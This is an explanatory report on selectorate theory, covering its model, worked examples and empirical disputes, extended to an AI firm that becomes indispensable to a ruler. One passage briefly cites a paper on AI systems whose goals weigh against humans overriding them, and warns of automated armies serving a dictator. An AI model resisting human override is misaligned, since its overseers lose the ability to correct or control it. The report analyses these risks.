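# Selectorate theory applied to a dominant AI firm in a ruling coalition

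## Rulers, supporters and the pool they come from

Selectorate theory, from political science, explains what rulers do by how many supporters a ruler needs to stay in office and how many people those supporters could come from. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed the theory. They published a formal model, *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, in the *British Journal of Political Science* in 2002 and a book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, in 2003.

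The book sets out to explain why leaders who bring peace and prosperity often lose office, while leaders who preside over corruption, war and misery often keep it. It assumes that all leaders want to stay in power, and explains the difference by whom each leader has to satisfy rather than by character. A ruler who depends on a dozen generals can make them all rich, but one who depends on ten million voters cannot, so she does better to provide things that benefit everybody, like clean water and courts that work. This is why corruption can help a ruler stay in power in one country and quickly bring one down in another.

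Selectorate theory's examples are kings, generals and presidents, not AI companies. The theory is still relevant to these companies because much of what rulers want from supporters is work, such as fighting, keeping order and collecting taxes. If one company's AI systems could do a large share of that work, the ruler might have to satisfy the company, and might no longer have to satisfy some existing supporters.

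### Who counts, and what they get

A tennis club can illustrate the terms. Suppose 300 people play there, 100 of them are adult members with a vote, and the chair keeps her post as long as 51 of those members back her.

- *Residents* are all the people who live in a country. In the club, they are the 300 players, children included.
- The *selectorate* is the people who have some say in choosing the leader, and S is their number. In the club, S is 100.
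- The *winning coalition* is the smallest set of selectorate members whose support keeps the leader in office, and W is its size. In the club, W is 51.
- A *challenger* is a rival who offers rewards to win away part of the leader's coalition, like a treasurer who runs against the chair.
- *Private goods* are rewards that the leader can give to chosen supporters and withhold from others. The chair might reserve the best evening courts for her 51 backers.
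- *Public goods* are benefits that reach everyone, supporters or not. If the chair resurfaces the courts, all 300 people play on them.

*The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger 2024) places the winning coalition within the selectorate, and the selectorate within the residents. The challenger, like the leader, needs a coalition of size W, and must take at least one of its members from the leader's coalition.

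The criteria for belonging to the selectorate vary from place to place. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, list the typical ones as birth and lineage, special skill or knowledge, wealth, and gender or age. Some selectorates have been very small. When Richard I of England died in April 1199, it was up to 197 barons and the pope to choose among three claimants. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2001), in *Political Competition and Economic Growth*, contrast that case with the Soviet Union, where nearly any citizen had some remote chance of rising to political prominence.

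Their examples of winning coalitions differ just as much. Every adult in Saddam Hussein's Iraq had a vote, but Saddam relied on the Republican Guard and his kinsmen to stay in power. Bill Clinton's coalition in 1992 was the 43 percent who voted for him or, more strictly, only as many of them as he needed to beat George Bush's 38 percent.

In this account, members of the coalition get privileges that other people do not, such as openings for corruption or protection from the law. The leader also needs them, because she falls if they defect to a rival and she cannot quickly find replacements. A supporter's importance therefore depends on how easily the leader could replace them, which matters a good deal when AI could do the same job.

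Few policies are purely private or purely public. National defence protects everybody, but it also makes money for defence contractors. According to the 2002 article, how much of a contract counts as a private reward depends on how the government awards it. Open bidding limits the contractor's gain, but a contract given to a crony regardless of product quality or cost overruns is mostly a private reward. The article takes another example from the political scientist Robert Bates's work on farm policy in Africa. Many governments there bought crops through state boards at a fixed price, usually below the world price, and then handed out cheap loans, fertiliser and seed. A higher crop price would have helped every farmer, whereas the subsidies went only to farmers the government chose.

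### A leader with a thousand dollars

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues use a small example to explain why the size of the coalition affects the kind of reward a leader offers. A leader has $1,000 to spend. She can spend it all on a public good worth $20 to each person in the country, or she can divide it among her supporters, in which case each one's share depends on how many there are.

A leader with $1,000 to divide among ten supporters can give each $100 in cash. They prefer that to a public good worth $20 to each of them, so she pays cash. With a hundred supporters, each would get only $10 and would prefer the public good. The cash share is $1,000 divided by the number of supporters, W, while the public good is worth $20 to each supporter regardless of W. The two are equal when W is 50, so the leader buys loyalty with cash when she has fewer than fifty supporters and with public goods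 when she has more.

The number of people outside the coalition doesn't affect that calculation. If the country has 1,000 residents, the public good is worth $20,000 in total, twenty times its cost, but a leader with ten supporters would still hand out the cash. She need not be cruel or stupid to do this, because if she chose the public good, a challenger could take her job by offering her ten supporters $100 each.

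In the full model, leaders provide a mixture of both kinds of goods, and the share of public goods rises gradually as W grows, at least where W is no more than about half of S, which the authors think is the usual case. Leaders also keep whatever they do not spend, so a leader decides both what to buy for her supporters and how little she can spend while keeping their support. The size of the selectorate affects the second decision.

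### Why supporters settle for less

A challenger can always promise to spend the whole budget on the people who bring him to power. In the model, the leader usually survives while spending less than that, because the challenger can't make a believable promise about what happens after he takes power.

Selectorate theory derives this result from affinity, meaning any reason a person might have to prefer one leader to another, from friendship to shared ideology. The sitting leader already knows who likes her and has built her coalition from those people. Nobody knows who likes the challenger until he takes office, when he finds out and rebuilds his coalition from the people closest to him. Some of those who put him in power then lose their places, so they get one large payment and afterwards only the public goods that everyone gets.

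In the Growth Lab's *Political Favoritism and Regime Stability* (2022), a transcript of a talk at Harvard, Bueno de Mesquita describes a defector's choice as one between an assured lump sum and an uncertain flow of later rewards.

The risk of defecting depends on W and S. If the new leader needs W supporters and can pick them from a pool of S people, an ordinary defector's chance of keeping a place in his lasting coalition is W/S, called the retention chance, or q. When a leader needs ten supporters and only twenty people are eligible, q is one half. If ten thousand are eligible, q is one in a thousand, and the current leader would have to treat a supporter very badly before defection looked attractive. This readiness to accept less from the leader, because a new leader might drop you, is the *loyalty norm*. It is strongest where the coalition is small and the pool is large. The leader survives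 as long as her offer is worth at least as much to her supporters as the challenger's, and a strong loyalty norm lets her meet that condition while giving them less.

The word "loyalty" is a little misleading, since supporters in the model don't have to feel any. Their loyalty also depends on their places being secure, which the original model ensures by making the sitting leader's coalition permanent. Zeilberger objects that many rulers have turned on their own inner circles, including Stalin, Mao, Idi Amin and Saddam Hussein. In her extension of the model, if supporters are as unsure of the leader as they are of the challenger, the leader loses the advantage and has to match the challenger's offer in full. A ruler who purges freely may therefore have to give the remaining supporters more.

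### Four kinds of regime

With W and S in hand, the familiar types of government become positions on two scales.

| Regime | Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | A defector's chance of a lasting place (W/S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military junta | Small | Small | Fairly good |
| Monarchy | Small | Small | Fairly good |
| Single-party regime or rigged elections | Small | Large | Very poor |
| Democracy | Large | Large | About one half |

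Juntas and monarchies both draw a few supporters from a narrow pool, either officers of a certain rank or nobles and royal relatives. Their leaders should rely on private goods to keep supporters, but the loyalty norm is weak because an officer or baron who changes sides has a decent chance of a place under the new ruler. Single-party regimes and systems with rigged elections combine a small coalition with a very large pool. Supporters there live on private goods and can easily lose them, which is why leaders, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues remark, most prefer an autocracy in which everybody has a vote and the elections are rigged. Coalition members would rather have a junta, a monarchy or a democracy, where the leader has to work harder to keep them. People outside the coalition get only public goods, so they want the coalition to be large.

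These are tendencies, and actual countries can be hard to place. In a single-party state, the 2002 article treats party membership as the sort of position that gives a person a say, which would make S the size of the party, whereas the 2001 article counts nearly the whole Soviet electorate. Democracies vary too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues write that in many Indian constituencies a local patron can deliver a block of votes, so party leaders have to satisfy a few patrons instead of many voters. They say the same of Boss Tweed's New York, Mayor Daley's Chicago and Mexico under the PRI, the party that ruled it until 2000. India generally scored between 0.90 and 0.95 on their index of democracy, but only 0.75 on their index of coalition size. It is disputed whether anyone can observe W and S well enough to settle such cases. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, an article on the theory's use for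 autocracies, casts doubt on how much the two concepts help where no working rules govern how power changes hands.

Of these examples, the patron who delivers votes is most like a powerful company. He is one person, but a leader who loses him loses far more than one vote.

### Adding an AI firm

In this report, a *dominant AI firm* is a company whose AI systems are well ahead of those of any other supplier available to the ruler. The definition is relative to the ruler because one government's options may differ considerably from the world market. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together accounted for 88 percent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces. Even in a market this concentrated, a government that can buy from all three faces no dominant firm, as long as the three are close in quality. It could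 easily face one if sanctions, secrecy rules or its own suspicions shut it out of most of the market. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that companies at the frontier might make a temporary advantage permanent by filing patents on an unprecedented scale, or by shaping regulation while they still have the influence to do so.

Selectorate theory raises the questions of whether a dominant AI firm can become a supporter no ruler can do without and whether its product can replace the other supporters.

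The loyalty norm works on ordinary supporters because a new leader can drop them. If the firm is a supporter and every possible leader needs it to run the army's systems or the tax office, a challenger who wins will need it as much as the incumbent did. Its chance of being retained is therefore close to one, whatever W/S is for everyone else. A supporter that no leader or challenger can hold power without is an *indispensable member*. The threat of being dropped, which makes a general settle for less, has little force against such a member, so it should be able to ask for more.

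The firm's product raises a different possibility. *Substitution* is the use of AI to do work for which the ruler previously needed human supporters. Go back to the leader with $1,000 and suppose she needs a hundred supporters, so that she provides the public good. If AI systems let her manage with forty, each of the forty can have $25 in cash, which beats $20, and the public good disappears. Nobody has changed the constitution or cancelled an election. (The example leaves out what she pays for the AI, and a dominant firm could charge a great deal.)

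The definitions, the effect of W on public goods and the loyalty norm are published results. Applying them to an AI firm extends the theory, and no published work seems to do so in full. Some recent writing on AI covers related questions. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about AI systems whose goals count against letting humans override them, mentions selectorate theory as the nearest formal relative of its own argument, then explains how the two problems differ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* discusses dictators' need for a coalition to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and warns that a dictator could build a totally loyal automated army and police force. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) argues from the history of democracy that elites extended the vote partly because they needed citizens as soldiers and educated workers, and that automation could remove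 this need by replacing them. He does not use the selectorate model.

The extension also depends on simplified parts of the model. The model assumes that every member of the selectorate contributes equally to a winning coalition and wants the same things. Gallagher and Hanson object that this makes members interchangeable, so that only the size of the coalition matters, not who is in it. An indispensable firm does not fit this assumption. Bueno de Mesquita left some room for such a firm when he said in the Harvard talk that coalitions can consist of blocs. He also said that he and his colleagues had studied corporations, but they treated the corporation as a small polity of its own, with shareholders as its selectorate, rather than as one supporter in somebody else's coalition.

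Substitution is also hard to reconcile with the 2002 model's assumption that W is set by a country's institutions, its laws and customs for choosing a leader, and stays fixed while the leader and the challenger compete. In later work, the theory does let leaders enlarge or shrink their coalitions when they expect trouble. In the talk, Bueno de Mesquita gave Jerry Rawlings of Ghana as the classic case of a ruler who enlarged his coalition to stay in power. But those are political decisions about whom to include. The claim that W falls when machines take over supporters' work goes further, and it holds only if the ruler needed those people for their work; voters who lose their jobs, for example, can still vote.

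## What a supporter costs the ruler

A ruler who replaces some of her supporters with AI saves what she was paying them, but a firm that becomes a supporter will also expect payment. Both amounts depend on a supporter's price, which in selectorate theory is the least a leader can give a supporter without losing him to a challenger. The 2002 article derives this price from a repeated game between leaders and challengers.

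### One round of the game

Each round begins with a budget, R. The leader first names her coalition and announces what she will spend on public goods and what each member will get in private goods. The challenger then names his coalition and makes a counter-offer from the same budget, since he would control the treasury if he won. The members of the selectorate, called selectors, then choose between the two simultaneously. The winner carries out the offer and keeps whatever money remains. The loser leaves the game permanently, and a new challenger appears in the next round.

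The leader loses office only if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and at least W members of the challenger's coalition choose him. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues compare this to a constructive vote of no confidence, in which a parliament can dismiss a head of government only by choosing a successor.

Affinity determines who joins which coalition. Suppose a leader needs ten supporters out of 1,000 selectors. She picks the ten who like her most. The challenger tries to recruit whichever of those ten likes her least, and fills his other nine places with the selectors who like her least overall. The leader therefore only has to satisfy her tenth-keenest supporter, because the other nine get the same rewards and like her more. She gains nothing by rewarding an eleventh, because the challenger needs ten backers anyway and would take two from her side instead of one.

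Affinities in the model are very small, so liking the leader does little more than break ties. If people liked her enough, she could keep them without paying them anything. Selectors' affinities for the challenger are still unknown, and every possible ranking of selectors by affinity is equally likely, so each has a W/S chance of being retained if he takes power. The challenger cannot commit to keeping the people who bring him to power, and they cannot commit to him either, since they might find that they dislike him.

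### The survival condition

When the challenger approaches a supporter, the supporter compares two streams of rewards. Rewards count for less the later they arrive, and each round of delay multiplies their value by a factor δ (delta). If δ is 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now, and a dollar in every round forever, starting now, is worth $10.

Let m be the amount the leader spends each round. Write v(m) for what a coalition member gets out of that spending, public and private goods together, and u(m) for what an outsider gets, which is the public goods alone. Let a stand for the small extra value the supporter gets from having a leader he likes. Staying loyal is then worth

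[v(m) + a] / (1 − δ)

The challenger will spend the entire budget in his first round, which is worth v(R) to the defector. After that he is the incumbent, in the same position as the old leader, and he spends m as she did. The defector is inside the new coalition with probability W/S and outside it otherwise. Defecting is therefore worth

v(R) + [δ / (1 − δ)] × [(W/S) v(m) + (1 − W/S) u(m)]

The leader spends just enough to make these two amounts equal. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms gives the article's survival condition:

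(1 − δW/S) v(m) − (1 − δ) v(R) − δ(1 − W/S) u(m) + a = 0

The v(m) term is the value of a secure place, minus the part a defector could expect to recover under the new leader. The v(R) term is the challenger's payment, scaled down because it comes only once. The u(m) term accounts for the public goods a defector still has if he loses his place. If those are generous, losing the place hurts less, and the leader has to pay more to keep him.

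*Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) states the same comparison more simply. The leader survives if the challenger's offer in the current round beats the leader's by no more than the future private goods a supporter risks losing by defecting.

### Three leaders with the same budget

The condition becomes much simpler if the leader hands out only private goods, supporters value each dollar equally, and affinity is negligible. A member then gets m/W, an outsider gets nothing, and the leader must spend

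m = (1 − δ)R / (1 − δW/S)

The 2002 article does not include this formula, and it assumes that extra rewards are worth less to people the more they already have. But the formula follows directly from the article's condition and simplifies the arithmetic. With R = 1,000 and δ = 0.9, the formula gives the following results.

| Winning coalition (W) | Selectorate (S) | W/S | Leader must spend (m) | Each supporter gets |
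|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 101 | 10.1 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 182 | 18.2 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 182 | 0.36 |

When the leader has ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000, the challenger can offer one of those supporters 100 at once, about ten times the 10.1 the leader pays him each round. But the leader's payments continue every round, so they are worth 101 today. If he defects, he gets the 100 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of a place in the challenger's coalition, which would be worth another 91. That chance adds about 0.9, so he is no better off, and the leader keeps 899 of the 1,000.

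When only twenty people are eligible, the same supporter has an even chance of staying on under the new ruler, and his price rises to 18.2. A leader with 500 supporters out of 1,000 also has to spend 182 in total, because W/S is again one half, but each of her supporters gets 0.36. W/S therefore determines how much of the budget the leader has to spend, and that amount is divided among W supporters. A ruler who used to need 500 supporters from a pool of 1,000 and now needs only 10 would spend less overall and pay each remaining supporter 28 times as much.

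A larger selectorate saves the leader money by lowering m, but m never falls below (1 − δ)R, which is 100 here, because the challenger can still make his one big payment however many people are eligible. With a selectorate of 1,000, m is already within a dollar of that minimum.

A bigger budget helps the challenger as well as the leader. In the simplified formula, doubling R doubles both what the leader must spend and what she keeps.

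The effect of δ, which measures the supporters' patience, is less obvious. If δ drops from 0.9 to 0.5 in the first case, the leader has to spend 503 instead of 101, because impatient supporters care more about the challenger's big payment and less about the secure places that only the leader can offer. In selectorate theory, then, patience lets the leader pay her supporters less, whereas political scientists often treat it as something that helps people cooperate.

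All these amounts depend on the defector being sure of his first payment. The University of Chicago's *Institutions, Incentives, and Power* (2023), a set of lecture slides, presents a one-round version in which the challenger picks his coalition before he pays anybody. Even the first payment is then uncertain, so the leader need spend only (W/S) × R, which is 10 in the first case and 500 in the other two. The same leaders have to spend more in both versions, but the amounts differ a lot. A leader with few supporters and a large selectorate faces a far greater threat from a challenger who can pay in advance than from one who can't.

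The slides also explain why challengers tend to promise public goods that leaders do not provide. In their model, a public good is worth 1 to every citizen and costs p. The leader provides it only if p is less than W, because she can deliver private goods to the W people she needs. The challenger can offer private goods only as a lottery among all S members of the selectorate, so he promises the public good whenever p is less than S. If the good costs 100, the leader needs 10 people and the selectorate has 1,000 members, the challenger will promise a good that the leader does not provide.

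### What each group wants from institutions

If leaders can buy only private goods, each coalition member is worse off as the coalition grows, at least until it reaches half the selectorate. The total amount of private goods rises, but more slowly than the number of people sharing it. This result changes once leaders can also buy public goods.

Suppose each person's benefit is the square root of the public goods plus the square root of his private goods, so that each extra unit is worth less than the last. A unit of public goods costs 50. A unit of private goods for every supporter costs W, since the leader has to buy one for each of them. If R is 1,000, S is 1,000 and δ is 0.9, the survival condition gives these results:

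| Winning coalition (W) | Leader spends | Share of that on public goods | Benefit to a coalition member | Benefit to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 17% | 1.30 | 0.22 |
| 30 | 24 | 38% | 1.13 | 0.42 |
| 100 | 73 | 67% | 1.48 | 0.99 |
| 500 | 504 | 91% | 3.33 | 3.03 |

A member's benefit falls as the coalition grows from 10 to 30, because the private goods are shared among more people. It then rises, because in a larger coalition a defector has a better chance of a place under the next leader and loses less if he doesn't get one. With ten supporters, an outsider has about a sixth of what a member has. With 500, the gap is less than a tenth, so the threat of exclusion is weak and the leader has to spend half the budget.

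The leader with ten supporters spends 14 here and 101 under the simplified formula. The difference comes entirely from the square roots, which make a single enormous payment from a challenger much less tempting. The published results concern the direction in which spending changes. For W up to about half of S, a leader spends more as W or R grows and less as S or δ grows. None of the figures here are estimates of what a real ruler pays.

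The leader wants a small winning coalition (W) and a large selectorate (S), while outsiders want a large W and a small S. According to the model, even someone with no say in choosing the leader is better off when other people lose their say and W stays the same, because the loyalty norm weakens and the leader has to spend more. Coalition members also prefer a small selectorate, but their view of W depends on its current size. In a small royal court, the courtiers and the king both want to keep newcomers out. If the court grows past the turning point, its members do better by letting in still more people, but the king does not. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this helps explain how some monarchies became more democratic.

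In an example by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith with 10,000 selectors, members' welfare drops sharply as the coalition grows, doesn't reach its lowest point until the coalition has 377 members, and then recovers slowly. Below 377, a purge would benefit the leader and any member who was certain to survive it, but few members are certain. If a supporter knows that the leader likes him least, he will go over to a challenger as soon as he expects a purge. If nobody knows how the leader ranks them, everyone has reason to worry, and the expected loss outweighs the expected gain. A leader who wants a smaller coalition therefore has to hide her preferences and act without warning.

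Saddam Hussein did so in July 1979, six days after he became president of Iraq. He called the leading figures of the government to party headquarters, announced that he had discovered a plot, and read out 68 names one at a time. Guards escorted the accused from the room, and the regime later executed 22 of them. The men whose names he had not read out cheered him. (The plot was probably an invention.)

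The model does not predict coups, because the leader can always afford to match the challenger's best offer and so never loses office. To explain why some leaders last longer than others, the authors suggest that money left over after paying the coalition serves as a reserve in a crisis. That is plausible, but they add it to the game rather than derive it from the game.

### When the leader needs more than half

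All of this reverses when W is greater than half of S. Suppose a challenger needs 750 of 1,000 selectors. The leader then has to hold only 251 of them, not 750, because that leaves the challenger at most 749. The article calls this a blocking equilibrium, as opposed to the holding equilibrium described so far.

Raising W now reduces the number of people the leader must satisfy, which is S − W + 1. She spends less and shifts from public goods back towards private ones. If she uses only private goods, the same calculation gives total spending of about 43 when W is 750, compared with 182 when W was 500, because the challenger has to spread his budget over 750 people while she concentrates hers on 251. A larger selectorate now makes her spend more, rather than less, because it increases the number of people she must hold. The effects of R and δ stay the same.

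A rule that demands very broad agreement to remove a leader protects her, even though it looks more inclusive. This may be why such systems are rare. The protection depends on how leaders lose office. If they fall as soon as they have fewer than W supporters, whether or not a challenger has assembled a coalition, a leader can't survive just by blocking a challenger's coalition. Leaders may then pay for more supporters than they need, so that a challenger has to win over several of them instead of one.

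### Supporters who doubt the leader too

The formulas so far assume that supporters are sure of their places with the sitting leader. Zeilberger examines how a leader's concessions change when they are not, and one can add the same doubt to the simplified formula. Let r be the chance that a supporter who stays loyal keeps his place under the current leader. In the original model r is 1. If it can be lower, the leader has to spend

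m = (1 − δ)R / [1 − δ + δ(r − W/S)]

The value of m now depends on the gap between r and W/S, which is how much safer a supporter is with this leader than with the next one. For the leader with ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000, m is 101 when r is 1, 111 when r is 0.9, 185 when r is 0.5 and 552 when r is 0.1. When r falls to 0.01, the same as a defector's chance under the challenger, she has to spend all 1,000, because her supporters are no safer with her than with him. An occasional purge therefore seems to add little to what she must spend, and only a very erratic ruler seems to lose most of her advantage.

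The doubt may also fade with time. In the original model, a new leader discovers everyone's affinity at once. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) instead assumes that she learns it gradually, partly because supporters pretend to like her and she pretends to like them. Each round she has some chance of identifying each supporter she dislikes, and she replaces those she identifies. Suppose she likes half of her first coalition and has a 20 percent chance per round of identifying each of the others. A supporter's risk of being replaced is then 10 percent in the first round, but only about 2 percent if he is still in the coalition ten rounds later, because she has already removed most of the people she dislikes.

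New leaders should therefore pay more than established ones. The example given is Fidel Castro, who took power in 1959 with a cabinet of 21. Two ministers were gone by the end of that year, and he replaced four more in 1960. The expected decline also appears in data on 165 countries, although a leader's time in office matters much less than the size of her coalition.

A challenger who wins also learns slowly which of his backers he dislikes, so they might keep their places for years. That would make defecting to him less risky than W/S suggests.

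### Where an AI firm does not fit

The formulas above use two numbers, W and S, to describe everyone the leader deals with. This works because, in the model, all selectors have equal weight and the same tastes, and any one of them can replace any other. A dominant AI firm could break all three assumptions.

Because selectorate theory gives supporters equal weight, W, the size of the winning coalition, is a head count. If a firm's systems did the work of 200 officers, a ruler might need 50 other people with the firm's support, or 250 without it, so no single W would describe how many supporters she needed. The number a challenger needed would also depend on whether the firm joined him.

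The model uses one function, v, for every member's benefit because it assumes that all members have identical tastes. But a colonel may want a house and a pension, while an AI firm is more likely to want government contracts, access to state records, permission to build power plants or protection from lawsuits. Some of these cost the treasury almost nothing, so R would no longer limit what the leader or the challenger could offer. The model also applies the same δ to everyone, although a firm that expects its product to be far better in two years might weigh the future differently from an officer close to retirement.

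W/S is a supporter's chance of joining a new leader's coalition only if that leader can choose any W people and does so by affinity alone. He would have to include a sole supplier, so the ordinary formula understates what a ruler must pay to keep an indispensable firm's support.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues knew they were simplifying, and say they explored some alternatives in companion models. They also suggest letting members of an ethnic or religious group share an affinity for the same leader, but they left that for later work. This change would let the model handle blocs of voters, but it would not be enough for an AI firm, because the firm's importance comes from the work its systems do and has little to do with which leader it prefers.

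## How well the theory has stood up to tests

No government publishes a list of the supporters its leader can't do without, so anyone testing selectorate theory has to estimate W and S indirectly. Much of the argument over the evidence is about how to do that.

*The Logic of Political Survival* took its estimates mostly from Polity, a dataset that rates countries' political institutions. Bormann, Eichenauer and Hug (2016), in *Ethnic winning coalitions and the political economy of aid*, set out the scoring. A country gets one point for each of these conditions:

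- The regime is not military.
- The chief executive did not inherit office or win it in a rigged, unopposed election.
- Recruitment to the top office is open.
- The country has a competitive party system.

Dividing the total by four gives a W of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. S comes from a single item about how the country selects its legislature and can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

These numbers are not head counts, so a score of 0.75 does not mean a country has three times as many essential supporters as one with a score of 0.25. The book calls the measures "crude and primitive" but good enough to show whether politics tends in the direction the theory predicts.

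Some of the scores can't be right. The winning coalition (W) is part of the selectorate (S), so W should never exceed S, but Bormann and colleagues found that it did in 1,513 of 12,459 observations.

The loyalty norm has a worse problem. Clarke and Stone (2008) report in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* that W and W/S have a correlation of 0.99 in these data, where 1 would mean that they always move together. Nobody can separate the effect of W/S from that of W alone with data like these, so the book's tests can't show whether the loyalty norm exists. That norm is the part of the theory that matters most for a firm no leader can drop.

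### The dispute over democracy

W also correlates at about 0.8 with standard measures of democracy. If people live longer where W is high, the reason might be the size of the coalition or something else about democracies, like a free press. To separate these explanations, researchers usually put both variables into a regression, which estimates how each one relates to the outcome while holding the other constant.

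Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then controlled for democracy using only the residuals, the part of the score that W and S failed to predict. They treated income the same way. But these residuals are uncorrelated with W, so the estimated effect of W includes everything that W and democracy have in common. Clarke and Stone proved that the estimate for W is the same as if democracy had been left out of the regression, a problem statisticians call omitted-variable bias.

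Clarke and Stone examine the original estimate that national savings rise by 12.64 as W goes from 0 to 1. To find the bias in it, they multiply the amount by which each control rises with W by that control's own effect on savings. This gives 1.01 × −7.74, or about −7.8, for democracy and 3.69 × 6.24, or about 23.0, for income. The total bias is 15.22, and subtracting it from 12.64 leaves −2.58, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

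Government spending is a more direct test, since the theory predicts that leaders with large coalitions have to spend more. The original estimate for W was 2.32. After the correction, it was −4.47 and statistically significant, so larger coalitions went with lower spending.

Clarke and Stone re-estimated 70 of the book's results. In 28 cases W or W/S was no longer significant, and in another five it was significant but its effect had changed direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The book estimated that life expectancy was almost 13.5 years higher under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, but by Clarke and Stone's estimate that difference was more than four times too large. The results that did not hold up included those the book's authors considered most important, on government spending, economic growth and civil liberties.

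Larger coalitions were still associated with more investment, trade, doctors and immunity to measles, and these links were stronger than the book had reported. Weaker links remained with girls' secondary education and birth weight. But coalition size (W) had no significant relationship with any of the book's three indicators of private goods, which were black markets, construction and corruption.

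Poor data could have caused some of these failures, so Clarke and Stone tried again with a measure of W/S drawn from work by the political scientist G. Bingham Powell. Ten results significantly contradicted the theory, 17 were insignificant and two supported it.

Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who developed the theory, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the criticism of residuals but not the conclusion that W fails to predict public goods and private benefits. Their new tests control for the elements of democracy other than W and do not use residuals.

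Researchers still disagree about what to hold constant. If a large coalition is how democracy produces its benefits, a regression that controls for democracy as a whole removes part of what the theory is meant to explain. W also shares most of its components with the Polity democracy score, so the corrected regressions compare countries with the same total score but different mixes of components. This is a hard test, and failing it doesn't refute the theory, but it does undermine the book's stronger claim that coalition size explains more than democracy does.

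### Where no rule governs succession

Gallagher and Hanson argue in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* that W and S may have no clear meaning in many autocracies, in which case a better statistical method would not help. In an election, the rules determine who can vote and how many votes a winner needs, so S and W exist before anybody votes. Many autocracies have no working rules of this kind.

Suppose a president-for-life dies. The constitution names the speaker of parliament as his successor, but the presidential guard controls the capital. W could be a majority of parliament, the guard's officers, or some combination of the two. Observers may not be able to tell which until somebody has won, and the answer could be different in a second struggle in the same country. In the model, by contrast, the leader and the challenger both know W before they make their offers.

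Gallagher and Hanson also argue that the measurement flaws cast doubt on the book's findings, including its central claims about how long rulers survive. Finally, they object that the book's restrictive assumptions make the idea of a selectorate less useful than it was in earlier work on authoritarian politics. They conclude that the theory is "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

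The objection about missing rules is probably weaker where a party committee or a royal council actually chooses the leader. It applies strongly to an AI firm, which could become essential to a ruler without any rule giving it a say in who governs.

### A finer measure

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced the five-point scale with an index that takes thousands of values. Their data come from V-Dem (Varieties of Democracy), a project that surveys country experts about political institutions as far back as 1789. The index has four components:

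- the autonomy of the body that monitors elections
- the autonomy of opposition parties
- how far barriers keep political parties from taking part
- whether power passes by heredity or within the military or a single party

The last component is the highest of the three scores for hereditary, military and party succession, with its sign reversed so that closed succession lowers W.

The components have different scales. For each one, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith subtract the average across all countries and years and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. They then average the four results:

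w = ¼ × Σ [(component − its mean) / its standard deviation]

A country that is one standard deviation above average on two components and exactly average on the others gets a w of 0.5. A last step stretches the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1:

W = (w − lowest w) / (highest w − lowest w)

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith compared the index with eight widely used indicators of regime type, on 30 measures of what governments provide. The index generally fitted the data better, across all countries and within democracies and non-democracies separately. The result for non-democracies is the most useful, because it suggests the index does more than separate democracies from other countries. But a better fit does not show that leaders choose policies because of the size of their coalitions. Independent opposition parties, for example, might improve public services simply by exposing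 waste.

The index would be of little use for detecting an AI firm in a coalition. If a president handed her tax office and her drone fleet to one company and could no longer govern without it, W would stay the same, because the election monitors would be as independent as before, the opposition parties as free, and the rules of succession unchanged. W would also stay the same if she then dismissed 200 officers whose work the company's systems had taken over. It would fall if she later felt secure enough to ban the opposition, but nothing in the index would connect the ban with the company. A researcher who used this measure to test for an AI firm's influence could easily find no effect even if the firm had become indispensable.

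### Do threatened leaders change their coalitions?

In the extended version of selectorate theory, leaders widen W when they fear a mass uprising and shrink it when they fear a coup by their own supporters. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) tested this with the new index on up to 164 countries.

The analysis has two stages because leaders respond to threats that may never materialise. The first stage estimates the risk of a revolution, a coup or a change of leader in each country and year. The predictors include protests, economic growth, the size of the coalition and the leader's age, time in office and health. The study counts a leader as sick if a chronic disease would kill him within five years. Illness is a useful predictor because nobody chooses it, and because supporters of a dying leader have to start thinking about who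 will reward them next.

The second stage tests whether these risks predict the change in W from the year before the threat to two years after it. Both do, in the expected directions, with estimates of +0.139 for the risk of revolution and −0.392 for the risk of a coup. If the predicted risk of revolution rises by ten percentage points, W grows by about 0.014 on its scale from 0 to 1. If the predicted risk of a coup rises by the same amount, W shrinks by about 0.039.

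These are averages, and the effects depend a good deal on the coalition's starting size. In a second version of the analysis that accounts for starting size, a high risk of revolution is associated with expansion in small and medium coalitions but makes little difference in the largest. Coup risk is associated with contraction mainly in medium-sized coalitions. The published coefficients imply that coup risk predicts a smaller W only when W starts between about 0.12 and 0.84. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that a dictator who already depends on very few people will respond to a possible coup by cutting their number further.

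In this second version, actual revolutions and coups had no clear average effect on the direction of change. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith take this as support for their view that what leaders anticipate matters more than what happens. They also found that leaders who survived a high risk of removal had often changed their institutions a lot. Among leaders who lost office, a higher risk was not associated with larger changes. One interpretation they offer is that these leaders lost office because they had failed to respond to the risk.

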